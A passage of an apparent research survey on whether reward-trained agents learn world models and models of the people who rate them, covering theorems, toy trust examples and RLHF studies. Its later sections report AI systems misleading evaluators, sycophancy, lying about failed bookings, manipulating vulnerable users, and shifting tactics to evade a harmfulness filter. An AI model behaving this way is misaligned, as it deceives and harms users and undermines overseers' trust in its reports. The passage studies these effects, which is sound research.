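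The agent's choice shows that pushing is at least as likely to work as kicking, which excludes some combinations of transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues describe the result as ruling out even a partial determination of these probabilities, but this is true only for each probability taken alone. The theorem concerns only what a myopic agent must know, so such an agent could still have learned a full world model for some other reason.

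### Random choices and hidden states

The original theorem assumes a deterministic policy, but many model-free agents sample their actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to random policies with a failure rate below one half. The method stops working above that rate because an agent that chooses a button by tossing a coin picks the better one half the time, so it achieves at least half of the best possible success rate without having learned anything about the door. The error bound is also larger for random policies. For $p = 0.5$ and 25 attempts, it is 0.18 even with a failure rate of zero, compared with 0.10 for a deterministic agent.

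Cifuentes also replaced the millions of chains with just two. The agent chooses between succeeding $r$ times in a row (probability $p^r$) and failing $s$ times in a row (probability $(1-p)^s$). Richens and colleagues had used similar goals in their experiment. If $p$ is 0.3, an optimal agent prefers three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but prefers one success to four failures (24%). From these two choices, we can infer that $p$ lies between about 0.28 and 0.32. So an agent's choices can reveal a model even if the agent is not competent at extremely complicated goals. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, the error also falls faster with depth, in proportion to $\log n / n$.

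The extension to partly hidden environments is harder to interpret. Cifuentes proves that the theorem still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This seems impossible, since such an agent could never tell whether it had gone through the door.

The result holds because the goals still refer to the true states. After pressing a button, the agent can achieve the goal as well as any other agent by moving at random, because it will eventually push the door 25 times. It doesn't have to notice when it succeeds, but it must press the right button at the start, which requires knowing the odds. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking time might also make the result false, since moving at random would no longer be optimal. The Sokoban agents and the blind navigation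 agents had such a penalty.

Nayebi defines the tests in terms of observations and reaches a different conclusion. Two environments with different hidden states can produce the same observations, so good performance does not generally reveal the transition probabilities. But if two histories lead to clearly different predictions on the tests, an agent that does well must distinguish them in its memory. This fits the maps in the blind agents' memories. The guarantee covers only distinctions that the tests depend on, so an agent need not remember a wall that doesn't affect any of its tasks.

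### Extracting a model from Q-values

The proofs so far use only the agent's actions. Many model-free agents also estimate Q-values, which contain more information. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) uses these Q-values to recover transition probabilities from agents trained on several goals.

For a goal $g$ with reward $r_g$, a correct Q-value satisfies

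$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

where $V_g$ is the value of the next state under the agent's policy for that goal. Ordinary Q-learning uses experience of the environment to find the Q-values. Letcher and colleagues treat the Q-values, policy and rewards as known and solve for the transition probabilities.

A single goal is often not enough to determine the transition probabilities, as with the Crafter critic. Suppose an action can lead to room A, B or C, and for one goal the bracket is worth 1 in A, 0.5 in B and 0 in C. A Q-value of 0.5 could mean that the action always leads to B, or that it leads to A or C with equal probability. A second goal, for which the bracket is worth 1 in B and 0 in A and C, distinguishes these cases because its Q-value equals the probability of reaching B. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the two Q-values determine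 all three.

In a finite stochastic environment, as many goals as states are enough for almost all reward functions. Fewer goals suffice if each action can lead to only a few known states. One goal is enough in a deterministic environment if no two states have the same value. States in a maze with one exit often share a value, because all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. In stochastic environments, a single goal can be insufficient even if one knows its Q-values for every policy and discount factor.

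For larger problems, Letcher and colleagues use an algorithm called *P-learning*, which starts with a guess at the transition model and keeps the agent's Q-values fixed. At each step, it picks a state, an action and a goal, uses the model to predict the next state, and compares the two sides of the equation. It then adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The algorithm needs no further experience of the environment.

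They tested P-learning on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained an agent to move the fingertip to four positions, rewarding it only when the fingertip came close enough. The agent's Q-values were poor, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model was very accurate, with an error of 0.00012. This is possible because P-learning depends on how the values of different states relate to each other, so an error that raises them all by a similar amount largely cancels out.

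The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model and tested them on the real simulation. These policies performed almost optimally on three goals that the agent had never trained on: reaching a point twice as far away as any training position, bending the joints to given angles, and turning them at given speeds. The reward had never depended on speed, but the agent had to take speed into account to predict where the arm would go.

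Across networks of different sizes, agents that earned more reward also had more accurate world models, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Larger networks may improve reward and model accuracy separately, so the correlation does not show that a better model causes better performance.

A second experiment used MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. One agent was trained to reach positions and another to reach speeds, and the two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this as evidence that agents with very different goals can encode similar models. But the two models therefore also had nearly the same errors, and the shared extraction method could have caused some of them.

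Unlike the experiment by Richens and colleagues, these tests used model-free agents. They are the best evidence that ordinary training on several goals can produce accurate information about dynamics. But P-learning requires Q-values, and the DRC's critic estimates only the value of the current state. Letcher and colleagues also leave out environments where part of the state is hidden, and they have not tested the method in very large finite environments.

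### When the environment itself changes

An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt (2024) concerns agents that adapt to a large range of changes in their environment, rather than to new goals in a familiar one. It shows that these agents must have learned a causal model, which represents which variables influence which others.

Suppose the state consists of whether a lamp is on and whether a light sensor gives a high reading. The transition probabilities might show that the two nearly always go together, but not whether the lamp affects the sensor or the sensor controls the lamp. An agent can pursue any goal in this environment without knowing which is true. But it needs to know to predict what happens when someone covers the sensor, because the lamp will respond only if the sensor controls it. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge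 than pursuing new goals.

The Sokoban agents succeeded on new levels, but the rules of the puzzle never changed, so their success does not show the kind of robustness that the 2024 theorem requires.

### A recoverable model may not be a used one

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a world model, which doesn't establish that the agent uses it to plan. The conference record lists the paper as *General agents need world models* (2025), but "contain" describes the result more accurately than "need".

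In the door example, an agent could store which button to press for each $k$, with "right" for 0 to 6 and "left" from 7 onwards. This list doesn't contain the number 0.28, which the investigator calculates by finding that the answer switches at 7 and dividing 7 by 25. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, so about 50,000 stored answers would cover all the goals of this kind. Even a small network such as the DRC has far more parameters than that. A larger environment or a wider range of goals would make such a list impractical, and the agent would probably need a more compact representation. But the theorem doesn't determine what that representation is, or whether it forms a separate part of the network.

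The goals in the proof also require little planning. Cifuentes showed that an agent that has pressed the right button can choose its remaining actions at random. It has to know the probabilities but never has to use them to plan a route.

Reacher is a practical example of the same gap. The new policies could reach target speeds because the researchers extracted a model and trained them on it. Nothing suggests that the original agent could have used this information to pursue a target speed by itself. Letcher and colleagues call these abilities "implicit generalisation capabilities", but the agent has them only when combined with P-learning and a planner.

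Conversely, an agent might have an accurate model but plan so badly that its choices don't reveal it. Richens and colleagues admit that probing the network could find the model where their method fails.

They are more critical of interventions. In their view, researchers who edit a supposed world model and check whether behaviour changes to match are assuming that the agent responds sensibly to changes. By the 2024 theorem, this amounts to assuming a causal model from the start, so the argument risks being circular. This would be a serious problem if researchers took the sensible response for granted, but the Sokoban experiments tested for it. The agent sometimes did not respond as expected, for example when Taufeeque and colleagues edited the information about which box would move next.

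These theorems on goal-conditioned policies do not cover an agent with one fixed goal. For example, an agent's only goal might be to reach the right-hand end of a corridor, where each step to the right succeeds with some probability and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Always stepping right is optimal whether steps succeed 10% or 90% of the time, so the agent's policy shows which direction is better but not how likely a step is to succeed.

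The DRC is much closer to this case than to the general agents of the theorem. It has the same task in every level, and Sokoban violates the assumption that every state can be reached from every other. Richens and colleagues' theorem therefore does not predict the partial transition model in the DRC's weights. That model formed because it helped with one task, and experiments are needed to find out whether another single-goal agent will develop something similar.

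## What the game results predict for agents rewarded by people

In the games, a program computes the reward from the state of play. Many AI systems instead get their reward from people, who click on a video, rate an answer or pick the better of two answers. The person is then part of the agent's environment, because an answer can change what they believe, and those beliefs affect the next rating. From reward alone, the Sokoban network learned its routes and some of the puzzle's rules, and the blind navigation agents learned a rough map. An agent rewarded by people might therefore also learn a *human model*, a state representation or world model of what a person believes, wants or feels, and how that changes.

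In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) write that a recommender system that learns from clicks "must model implicitly" how its users' preferences change if it is to maximise reward. "Must" is too strong, because the inference assumes that a person can be treated like any other part of an environment, that reward tends to produce internal structures that bring more of it, that the reward carries enough information about people, and that modelling people would increase the reward.

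### How far the premises hold

Carroll, Foote and colleagues add a variable $\theta$ to the usual description of an environment to represent everything about a person that affects how they judge the agent, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition probabilities become $p(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$, and the reward depends on $\theta_t$ as well as on the state and action. Mathematically, a person's trust is then part of the environment's state, just as the position of a box is.

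But the agent can learn how $\theta$ changes only if it deals with the same person for several actions during training. If every answer goes to a new rater, the agent never experiences an earlier answer affecting a later rating. The same is true if the ratings come from a fixed *reward model*, a network trained to predict people's ratings, and the agent gives it one answer at a time. Earlier answers don't change the network as they can change a person's trust. The Overcooked agents had a similar limitation, because their simulated human never learned anything about its partner.

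The game results give mixed support to the idea that reward produces whatever structures are useful. The DRC and the blind agents fit this idea well. However, agents that had to divide landmarks among themselves often developed preferences for particular landmarks instead of inferring each other's goals, and no experiment has shown that a reward-trained agent has a world model of another player.

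A lack of information about people is probably not the main obstacle to an agent learning to model them. *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (Christiano, 2021) considers an AI trained to answer questions that learns to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly. Christiano thinks that giving the AI little information about people is a weak safeguard against this, partly because the training answers already contain enough information to infer how people understand the world. Still, an agent may never learn something it could in principle infer, particularly if knowing it brings no extra reward.

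### A conversation of two turns

In a small example, an assistant talks to a person who is either trusting or doubtful. A trusting person rates flattery 0.8 and a plain answer 0.7, while a doubtful person rates both 0.2. Flattery makes a trusting person doubtful half the time, a plain answer does so one time in ten, and a doubtful person stays doubtful after either.

If the assistant cares only about the current rating, it should flatter a trusting person. Over two turns, it should flatter on the last turn but not on the first:

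$$\text{flattery first: } 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 1.30$$

$$\text{plain answer first: } 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1.44$$

The plain answer costs 0.1 immediately and earns back 0.24 on the next turn. With a discount factor $\gamma$, it is better whenever $0.24\gamma$ exceeds 0.1, so whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.42. The difference grows with the length of the conversation, assuming that the assistant chooses as well as possible afterwards:

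| Turns left | Flattery first | Plain answer first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.72 | 2.04 |
| 10 | 4.15 | 5.30 |

Flattering a user can earn an assistant immediate reward but do permanent damage, like a greedy push that blocks a corridor in some Sokoban levels. One might expect training to produce look-ahead here too, with the assistant representing that flattery leads users to doubt it and that their doubt leads to low ratings.

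The assistant can choose between flattery and a plain answer without representing trust. Its value function can store 1.30 for flattery and 1.44 for a plain answer, and the assistant can pick the answer with the higher value. Training can produce these values by averaging the ratings that followed each kind of answer. An even simpler policy that only counts turns would be optimal in this example, because the best choice is a plain answer on every turn except the last, whether or not the person still trusts the assistant.

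### Why one reward scheme is not enough

The two totals don't determine what flattery does to people, just as the Q-values for a single goal don't determine what the actions do. Suppose people can also waver, and a wavering person rates either answer 0.5. The total would still be 1.30 if flattery made every trusting person waver instead of making half of them fully doubtful.

A second reward scheme could separate these cases. If the assistant sometimes earned a reward of 1 when a person came back the next day, and only fully trusting people came back, flattery would be worth 0.5 under the original dynamics and 0 if flattery made everyone waver.

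Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how quickly the possibilities shrink. They call two models of an environment *value equivalent* if, for a chosen set of policies and value functions, both models give the same result when one computes the value of a state from the values of the next states. With three states of mind and two kinds of answer, a transition model has 12 free numbers. Given two policies that between them cover both answers in every state, their bound says that two independent value functions leave at most 6 of these numbers open, and three leave none. (The bound ignores the fact that probabilities add up to 1, so two functions will often be enough.)

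Their result concerns models that designers build for planning, so it doesn't establish what a model-free network contains. An agent with two reward schemes could keep a separate list of values for each. But every new scheme would add another list, while a single model of how people's trust changes would work for all of them. An agent with several goals could therefore store less by modeling people, though it wouldn't have to model them.

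### What strengthens or weakens the prediction

If there is no second turn, the assistant gains nothing from knowing how trust changes. This agrees with the theorem on myopic agents by Richens and colleagues, and it makes the number of turns over which training adds up reward the most obvious condition for learning how trust changes. However, a longer horizon does not have a consistent effect on how an agent treats people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe three effects. An agent can learn a form of influence that takes $N$ steps only if its horizon is at least $N$ steps. A longer horizon can also make influence worthwhile even though it lowers reward at first. Finally, it can reveal the later losses from influence that raises reward immediately.

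The trust example belongs to the last kind, as does clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users disillusioned with the recommendations. In another of their examples, a longer horizon makes things worse. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, and showing him one gives the system a reward of −100. But it also makes him a believer, and each further one he is shown gives +100, so over three or more steps the system earns more by converting him. They prove a general version for cases where the person can change only once and permanently. If the average reward per step with the changed person exceeds the best average without the change, then for a long enough horizon every optimal policy changes the person.

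Even with a horizon of one, an agent can influence how a reader rates its answer by flattering the reader or hiding a mistake. It can learn to do this just from which answers get high ratings, without knowing what state of mind they produce.

Hidden states matter when they change the best action. In the example so far they do not, so suppose there is a third kind of answer, one with sources, which both kinds of person rate 0.5. On the last turn, flattery is now better only if the person is more likely than not to be trusting. The assistant cannot see trust, but doubtful people reply curtly 80% of the time and trusting people 20%. If $b$ is the probability of trust before an answer, the probability after the person's reply is

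$$b' = \frac{\ell_T\,k\,b}{\ell_T\,k\,b + \ell_D\,(1 - k\,b)}$$

Here $k$ is the chance that a trusting person still trusts the assistant after the answer (0.5 for flattery, 0.9 for a plain answer), and $\ell_T$ and $\ell_D$ are the chances of getting that reply from a trusting and a doubtful person. If the person is certain to trust the assistant at first, a curt reply to flattery lowers the probability of trust to 0.2, so the assistant should switch to sources. A curt reply to a plain answer lowers it only to 0.69, and flattery is still the better last answer. A second curt reply to a second plain answer lowers it to 0.29.

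With three kinds of answer and two kinds of reply, there are about 60 million possible histories after ten turns. An assistant could memorise what to do after each one, but a single number, updated after each reply, summarises everything that matters in them. A network that computed this update correctly for every answer would also contain the values of $k$, which are transition probabilities. It would therefore have part of a world model of the person, much as the DRC's extension kernels encode where a push takes a box.

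Experiments provide evidence that reward can produce summaries of this sort. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks with Q-learning on tasks where the agent cannot see the full state. In one, a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end. They compared each network's hidden state with the *belief*, the correct probabilities of the possible states given everything observed so far, by measuring the *mutual information* between them, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. The mutual information rose as the agents earned more reward. In a corridor of length 50, the best networks reached about 6.5 bits out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward.

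When the researchers added variables irrelevant to the best action, the hidden state lost information about them during training. By analogy, an agent should keep track of a rater's trust if that trust affects which answer is best, and may lose track of it otherwise. But mutual information between the hidden state and the belief can be high even when the belief is hard to read from the network, and a record of past observations would also contain the belief. The experiments therefore support the claim that the networks represent the state, but do not show that they could predict the results of actions they had not taken.

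Variety among people adds pressure to tell them apart only if different people call for different answers. Suppose half of all people react the opposite way, losing trust half the time after a plain answer and one time in ten after flattery. Over two turns, always opening with flattery earns 1.42 on average, and always opening with a plain answer earns 1.32. An assistant that could identify a person's group from their first message would earn 1.49. This is only 0.07 more than always opening with flattery, and the assistant may not learn to do it if other improvements bring more reward.

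The trust example needs little computation because the assistant has to consider only one future rating, whereas a route for a Sokoban box can be dozens of pushes long. If an agent has to prepare a person over many turns, for example by explaining one idea so that a later one makes sense, memory and repeated passes should matter more, as they did in the tasks of Ghugare and colleagues.

### How people differ from Sokoban

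| | Sokoban | People who give ratings |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | the whole board | words and ratings, but not beliefs |
| Effect of an action | always the same | varies from person to person and day to day |
| Rules | fixed | people learn about the agent and change how they react |
| Cost of a trial | almost nothing | a person's time |

An agent has more reason to represent people's beliefs, which are hidden, than a board it can look at again. The other differences mostly make a model of a person harder to learn. In Sokoban, an agent can see what a push does by trying it once, but ratings vary from one conversation to the next. If ratings are simply approval or disapproval, with probabilities equal to the numbers in the example, the total ratings for flattery first and plain first each have a standard deviation of about 0.64. An experimenter would need roughly 170 conversations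 of each kind before the difference of 0.14 reached twice its standard error, even for a single situation and people who all react alike.

Developers can avoid this by using a reward model or simulated users, but the agent then learns about the substitute. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on simulated conversations with a reward model of a patient, Charlie, as he was at the start. If Charlie approved of unhealthy thoughts then, the chatbot would keep encouraging them, even if he would later have questioned them. The chatbot could model the simulated Charlie accurately and still be wrong about the real one.

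The raters' view is also incomplete. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites a proof by Lang and colleagues that training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened can encourage deception. An agent trained this way would benefit from knowing what its raters can see, knowledge that has no counterpart in Sokoban.

The architecture also differs, because the DRC's memory is a grid that matches the puzzle's layout, and no memory layout fits a person's beliefs that well. A matching layout isn't essential, since the blind agents learned a map without one, though their map was rough.

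### Human models or response statistics

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that designers of very capable AI should be cautious about systems that model people. Their definition of a human model is broader than the one used here and includes an accurate predictor of people's yes-or-no approval. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network. If it has learned what people approve of, its designs might look good to the people checking them only because of that, so the check is no longer independent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject. Developers who reject bad designs and rebuild the system also select for designs that fool them, but more weakly, because they rebuild the system less often than training updates it.

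Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about manipulation, and describe modelling people as very close to manipulating them. A system with a good psychological model of people could work out what mistakes they might make and how they would respond to different behaviour. Manipulation of this kind requires a world model in the strong sense, because the system must forecast how people would respond to each possible action. The concern about independent checks applies equally to an agent without such a model that has learned only which answers people like.

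The rival view is that an agent needs only these *response statistics*. It would learn the average rating of each kind of answer in each kind of situation, perhaps including a rule such as "people rate the next answer lower after flattery", without representing anyone's state of mind. Research on the two-step task favours this view. Akam and colleagues found that some model-free strategies produce behaviour that looks model-based. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* reports that in simulations of the widely used original version of the task, planning did not earn more reward than model-free learning. An agent can therefore gain almost nothing from modelling its environment, even when the environment has a structure it could model.

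The source of the reward may also matter less than the task. In *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021), Rohin Shah of DeepMind argued that the task mainly determines how much a system models people. He said a system that answers physics questions needs to know much less about people than one that sells products. Garrabrant replied that feedback often covers how a system reached its answer, and that such feedback carries information about people even when the task does not. Shah largely accepted this for physics. Using numbers he said he had made up, he guessed that such feedback might increase the information about people tenfold in physics but by only 1% in sales.

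For an agent that gives single answers to a fixed reward model, response statistics are the simpler explanation and probably the right one. This explanation becomes less plausible as conversations get longer, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. In long conversations, the results of Lambrechts and colleagues make it likely that the agent represents the person's state. A world model of the person goes further, and the games provide little direct evidence for it. It would be most likely in an agent that pursues several goals with many different people, each over a long conversation.

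### Tests that could separate them

The cleanest tests would start with simulated people whose trust the experimenter knows, and would use the version of the example that includes sourced answers. Without sourced answers, trust never changes which answer is best, so failing to find a representation of trust in the agent would mean little.

A linear probe on the agent's memory should recover the person's trust better than a probe on the conversation. The baseline probe has to use the whole conversation so far, because a baseline limited to the latest reply would make the network look better than it is. If the agent started out as a language model, the same probe should also be run on the network from before reward training. Kumar and Garrabrant note that an AI trained on human text and video is much more likely to have a model of humans than an AI trained in an artificial world, so finding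 such a model after reward training does not show that reward produced it. To test for a world model, the probe would have to predict trust after each possible answer, including answers the agent would never give.

Experimenters should then change the agent's internal record of the person's trust from trusting to doubtful, and check whether its last answer switches from flattering the person to citing sources more often than it does after random changes of the same size. A network that only tracks the mood of a conversation might pass the probe test but fail this one, as the agents in the corridor game did.

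If the agent works out consequences on the spot, more time to compute before answering should help it. As in Sokoban, heuristics could also explain a gain. But if the agent is planning, the extra time should help most on early turns, when an answer affects many later ratings, and least on the last turn, when the agent only needs to estimate the person's present trust. Experimenters could test this by using identical opening messages and telling the agent in some conversations that it has one turn left and in others that it has ten.

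The most informative test would change the reward. After training the agent on ratings, experimenters would freeze its memory network and train only a small new output layer to maximise, for example, the number of people who come back the next day. The stored totals of 1.30 and 1.44 would not help with this goal, but a record of how trust changes would let the new layer learn from few conversations. Experimenters should compare the results with those from a network trained on single-turn ratings, since that training would not reward learning how trust changes. As with the model extracted from the Reacher agent, success would not show that the original agent used this information to plan.

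Experimenters could also change how people react. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a two-step task in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap, so a fixed rule for choosing actions stops working. A similar experiment could use simulated people, some of whom lose trust after flattery and others after plain answers, with each person occasionally switching. An agent that relied on fixed statistics about how people respond would keep giving the answer that used to work, while an agent with a model of the person would change its answer once it could tell from the replies that trust was falling for a different reason. It would do so even with combinations of person and reward not seen in training.

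## Tests on systems trained with human feedback

Experiments with human reward have mostly measured the trained system's behaviour, and few researchers have looked inside the network. Nearly all of these experiments start from a language model, whose training text already contains a great deal about people. A simulated robot hand from 2017 is the clearest case of an agent that learned from human judgements without first being trained on text.

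### The hand in front of the camera

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score or the built-in reward. The policies started with random weights. From time to time, a person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one. A separate network, the *reward predictor* $\hat r$, learned to give higher rewards to the behaviour people chose. It models the probability that someone prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

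$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where the sums run over the observations $o$ and actions $a$ in each clip. If the predicted rewards add up to 2 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the formula gives 73%. An ordinary model-free algorithm then trained the policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

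OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same method, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look to the evaluators as if the robot was grasping it. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

The agent could learn this trick without representing anything about the evaluators. Suppose the hand can be anywhere in a 10 × 10 × 10 grid of positions, and the object is in the eighth position from the camera. Ignoring perspective, the hand covers the object in the picture from any of the first eight positions along that line of sight, but it can grasp the object only from the eighth. If people prefer clips in which the hand seems to touch the object, all eight positions earn a high reward. An agent that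 moves at random is eight times as likely to reach one of these positions as to reach the one that allows a grasp. It then only has to learn which positions earned reward, and it would learn the same ones if a simple program had checked the picture instead of a person.

The agent also had no way to learn how people's judgements change, because it never observed the evaluators. The robot tasks in the 2017 paper used a discount factor of 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away still kept more than a third of its value. Those agents could therefore benefit from predicting far ahead, but only the effects of their own movements. The reward predictor is a human model in the broad sense of Kumar and Garrabrant, since it predicts approval, but the designers built it as a separate network outside the policy.

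Moving the camera would show how much the agent had learned about appearances. The hand would stay in the old line of sight if the policy had learned only a fixed set of rewarded positions, whereas a policy that had learned what blocks a view could move the hand into the new line of sight without further ratings, provided it received the camera's position as an input. Even that policy would represent only what the camera shows, which is simpler than what a person believes. OpenAI does not report running such a test or examining the network.

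Christiano and colleagues also found agents that exploited flaws in the reward predictor rather than fooling the person. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to very long rallies. The predictor had captured only part of what people wanted. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely prevents this, because people can rank the strange behaviour lower. It would not have helped with the robot hand, because the people comparing its behaviour were fooled by it.

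### Approval for a single answer

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) applies the same method to language models, with a reward model in place of the reward predictor. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people approve of the resulting answers because the answers are better or only because they look better.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. The second task was programming. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model for it, so a program earned a reward of 1 if it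 passed the two simplest tests available. This imitates the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. In both tasks, the model produced one answer and received one reward.

The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers within three minutes, and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes. The table shows how often the evaluators were wrong, and how often they accepted an output on problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

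| Task and reward | Errors before (%) | Errors after (%) | Wrong outputs accepted before (%) | Wrong outputs accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by between 6.0 and 14.3 percentage points, but the outputs became hardly more correct. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. They used the full three minutes for questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so they had not become careless. The programming result is less certain than the others because it comes from only ten evaluators and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049).

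After RLHF, the question-answering model defended wrong answers more consistently and made up more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that often passed all the evaluators' tests despite being wrong. Wen and colleagues suggest that models may learn to predict and exploit the tests people write. But a program that passes two easy tests will often pass other easy tests, so the programming model need not represent the person who writes the tests. The question-answering model need not represent people either, because arguments that score well with a reward model trained on people's judgements tend to persuade people.

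A further experiment suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the outputs became more correct, and the wrong ones misled people far less often.

Wen and colleagues examined the network's internals with a probe that others had developed to detect flawed programs from a *sleeper agent*, a model deliberately trained to write such programs when a trigger appears. The probe scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent but hardly better than chance (50%) on the models trained with RLHF. This result is not evidence for or against an internal model of the human evaluator, because the probe was built to detect signs that the output is bad, not a representation of what the evaluator will notice or believe.

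In April 2025, OpenAI encountered a similar problem with real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This tendency to please or agree with the user is called *sycophancy*. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so how much the new reward contributed is unknown.

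OpenAI describes its training as rating one response at a time. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. This resembles the assistant that maximizes only the current rating and therefore flatters a trusting person. Users who tried the update before its release liked it, as expected if flattery raises ratings immediately. The incident is therefore consistent with an agent that has learned which answers people like, and provides no evidence of one that forecasts how people change. OpenAI reported no analysis of the network.

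### When an answer affects a later rating

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) came closer to the conditions under which the game results lead us to expect a learned model of humans. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that had already been safety-trained, and had it talk to users simulated by other language models, which gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained the model to make well-rated conversations more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and repeated the process with new conversations.

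| Conversation | Turns | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | encourage users who want to take drugs, steal or be violent |
| Politics | 1 | agree strongly with the user, however extreme their view |
| Booking a trip | 2 | claim that a failed booking succeeded, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | 2 | leave out the dangers, so that more users go ahead |

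The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The researchers found similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

The advice conversations are the most relevant to models of humans, because the first answer changes the user, which affects a later rating. In the simulation, users who take the risk have a good experience, so they rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but the result does show that training can teach a model to influence someone for the sake of later approval. The model could learn this without predicting what the user will do, because training only has to reinforce the first answers that tended to be followed by good ratings, as with the stored totals in the two-turn flattery example.

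The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether long conversations would lead a model to represent how people change.

In another experiment, only a small share of the therapy users gave a thumbs-up to harmful encouragement. The background text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and that the others were independent. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

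A simplified calculation shows how little reward the model could gain by treating vulnerable users differently. Suppose the 2% of users who are vulnerable rate encouragement 1 and good advice 0, and everyone else does the reverse. Always giving good advice earns 0.98 on average, always giving encouragement earns 0.02, and giving each group the answer it prefers earns 1.00. The extra 0.02 over always giving good advice was evidently enough for the model to learn to treat the groups differently. One likely reason is that the original model could already recognise a gullible person from a description, so training only had to connect this to a different answer.

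The model may not have needed the concept of gullibility. Williams and colleagues report that the result holds even when the text does not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, and that the exact difference between the groups does not matter. A rule that links any recognisable cue to the answer that pleases the users who show it would be enough. The response-statistics view predicts this, though the model might also represent what these users want.

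The researchers asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before it replied, which it had not done during training. They did not examine the network's activations. The model nearly always justified harmful answers as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to manipulate users for their own benefit. The researchers caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so this may not be the direct evidence of a plan to influence someone that it appears to be. They found that the reasoning often bent the facts to justify whatever training had rewarded, which suggests that some of it was an excuse for a learned response.

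The researchers also tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but talked more users out of booking. Because the filter was in place during training, the model could have found the new tactic by trial and error. Switching to the new tactic as soon as the old one stopped working, without further training, would be stronger evidence that it had an internal model of people.

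### What chat models store about the user

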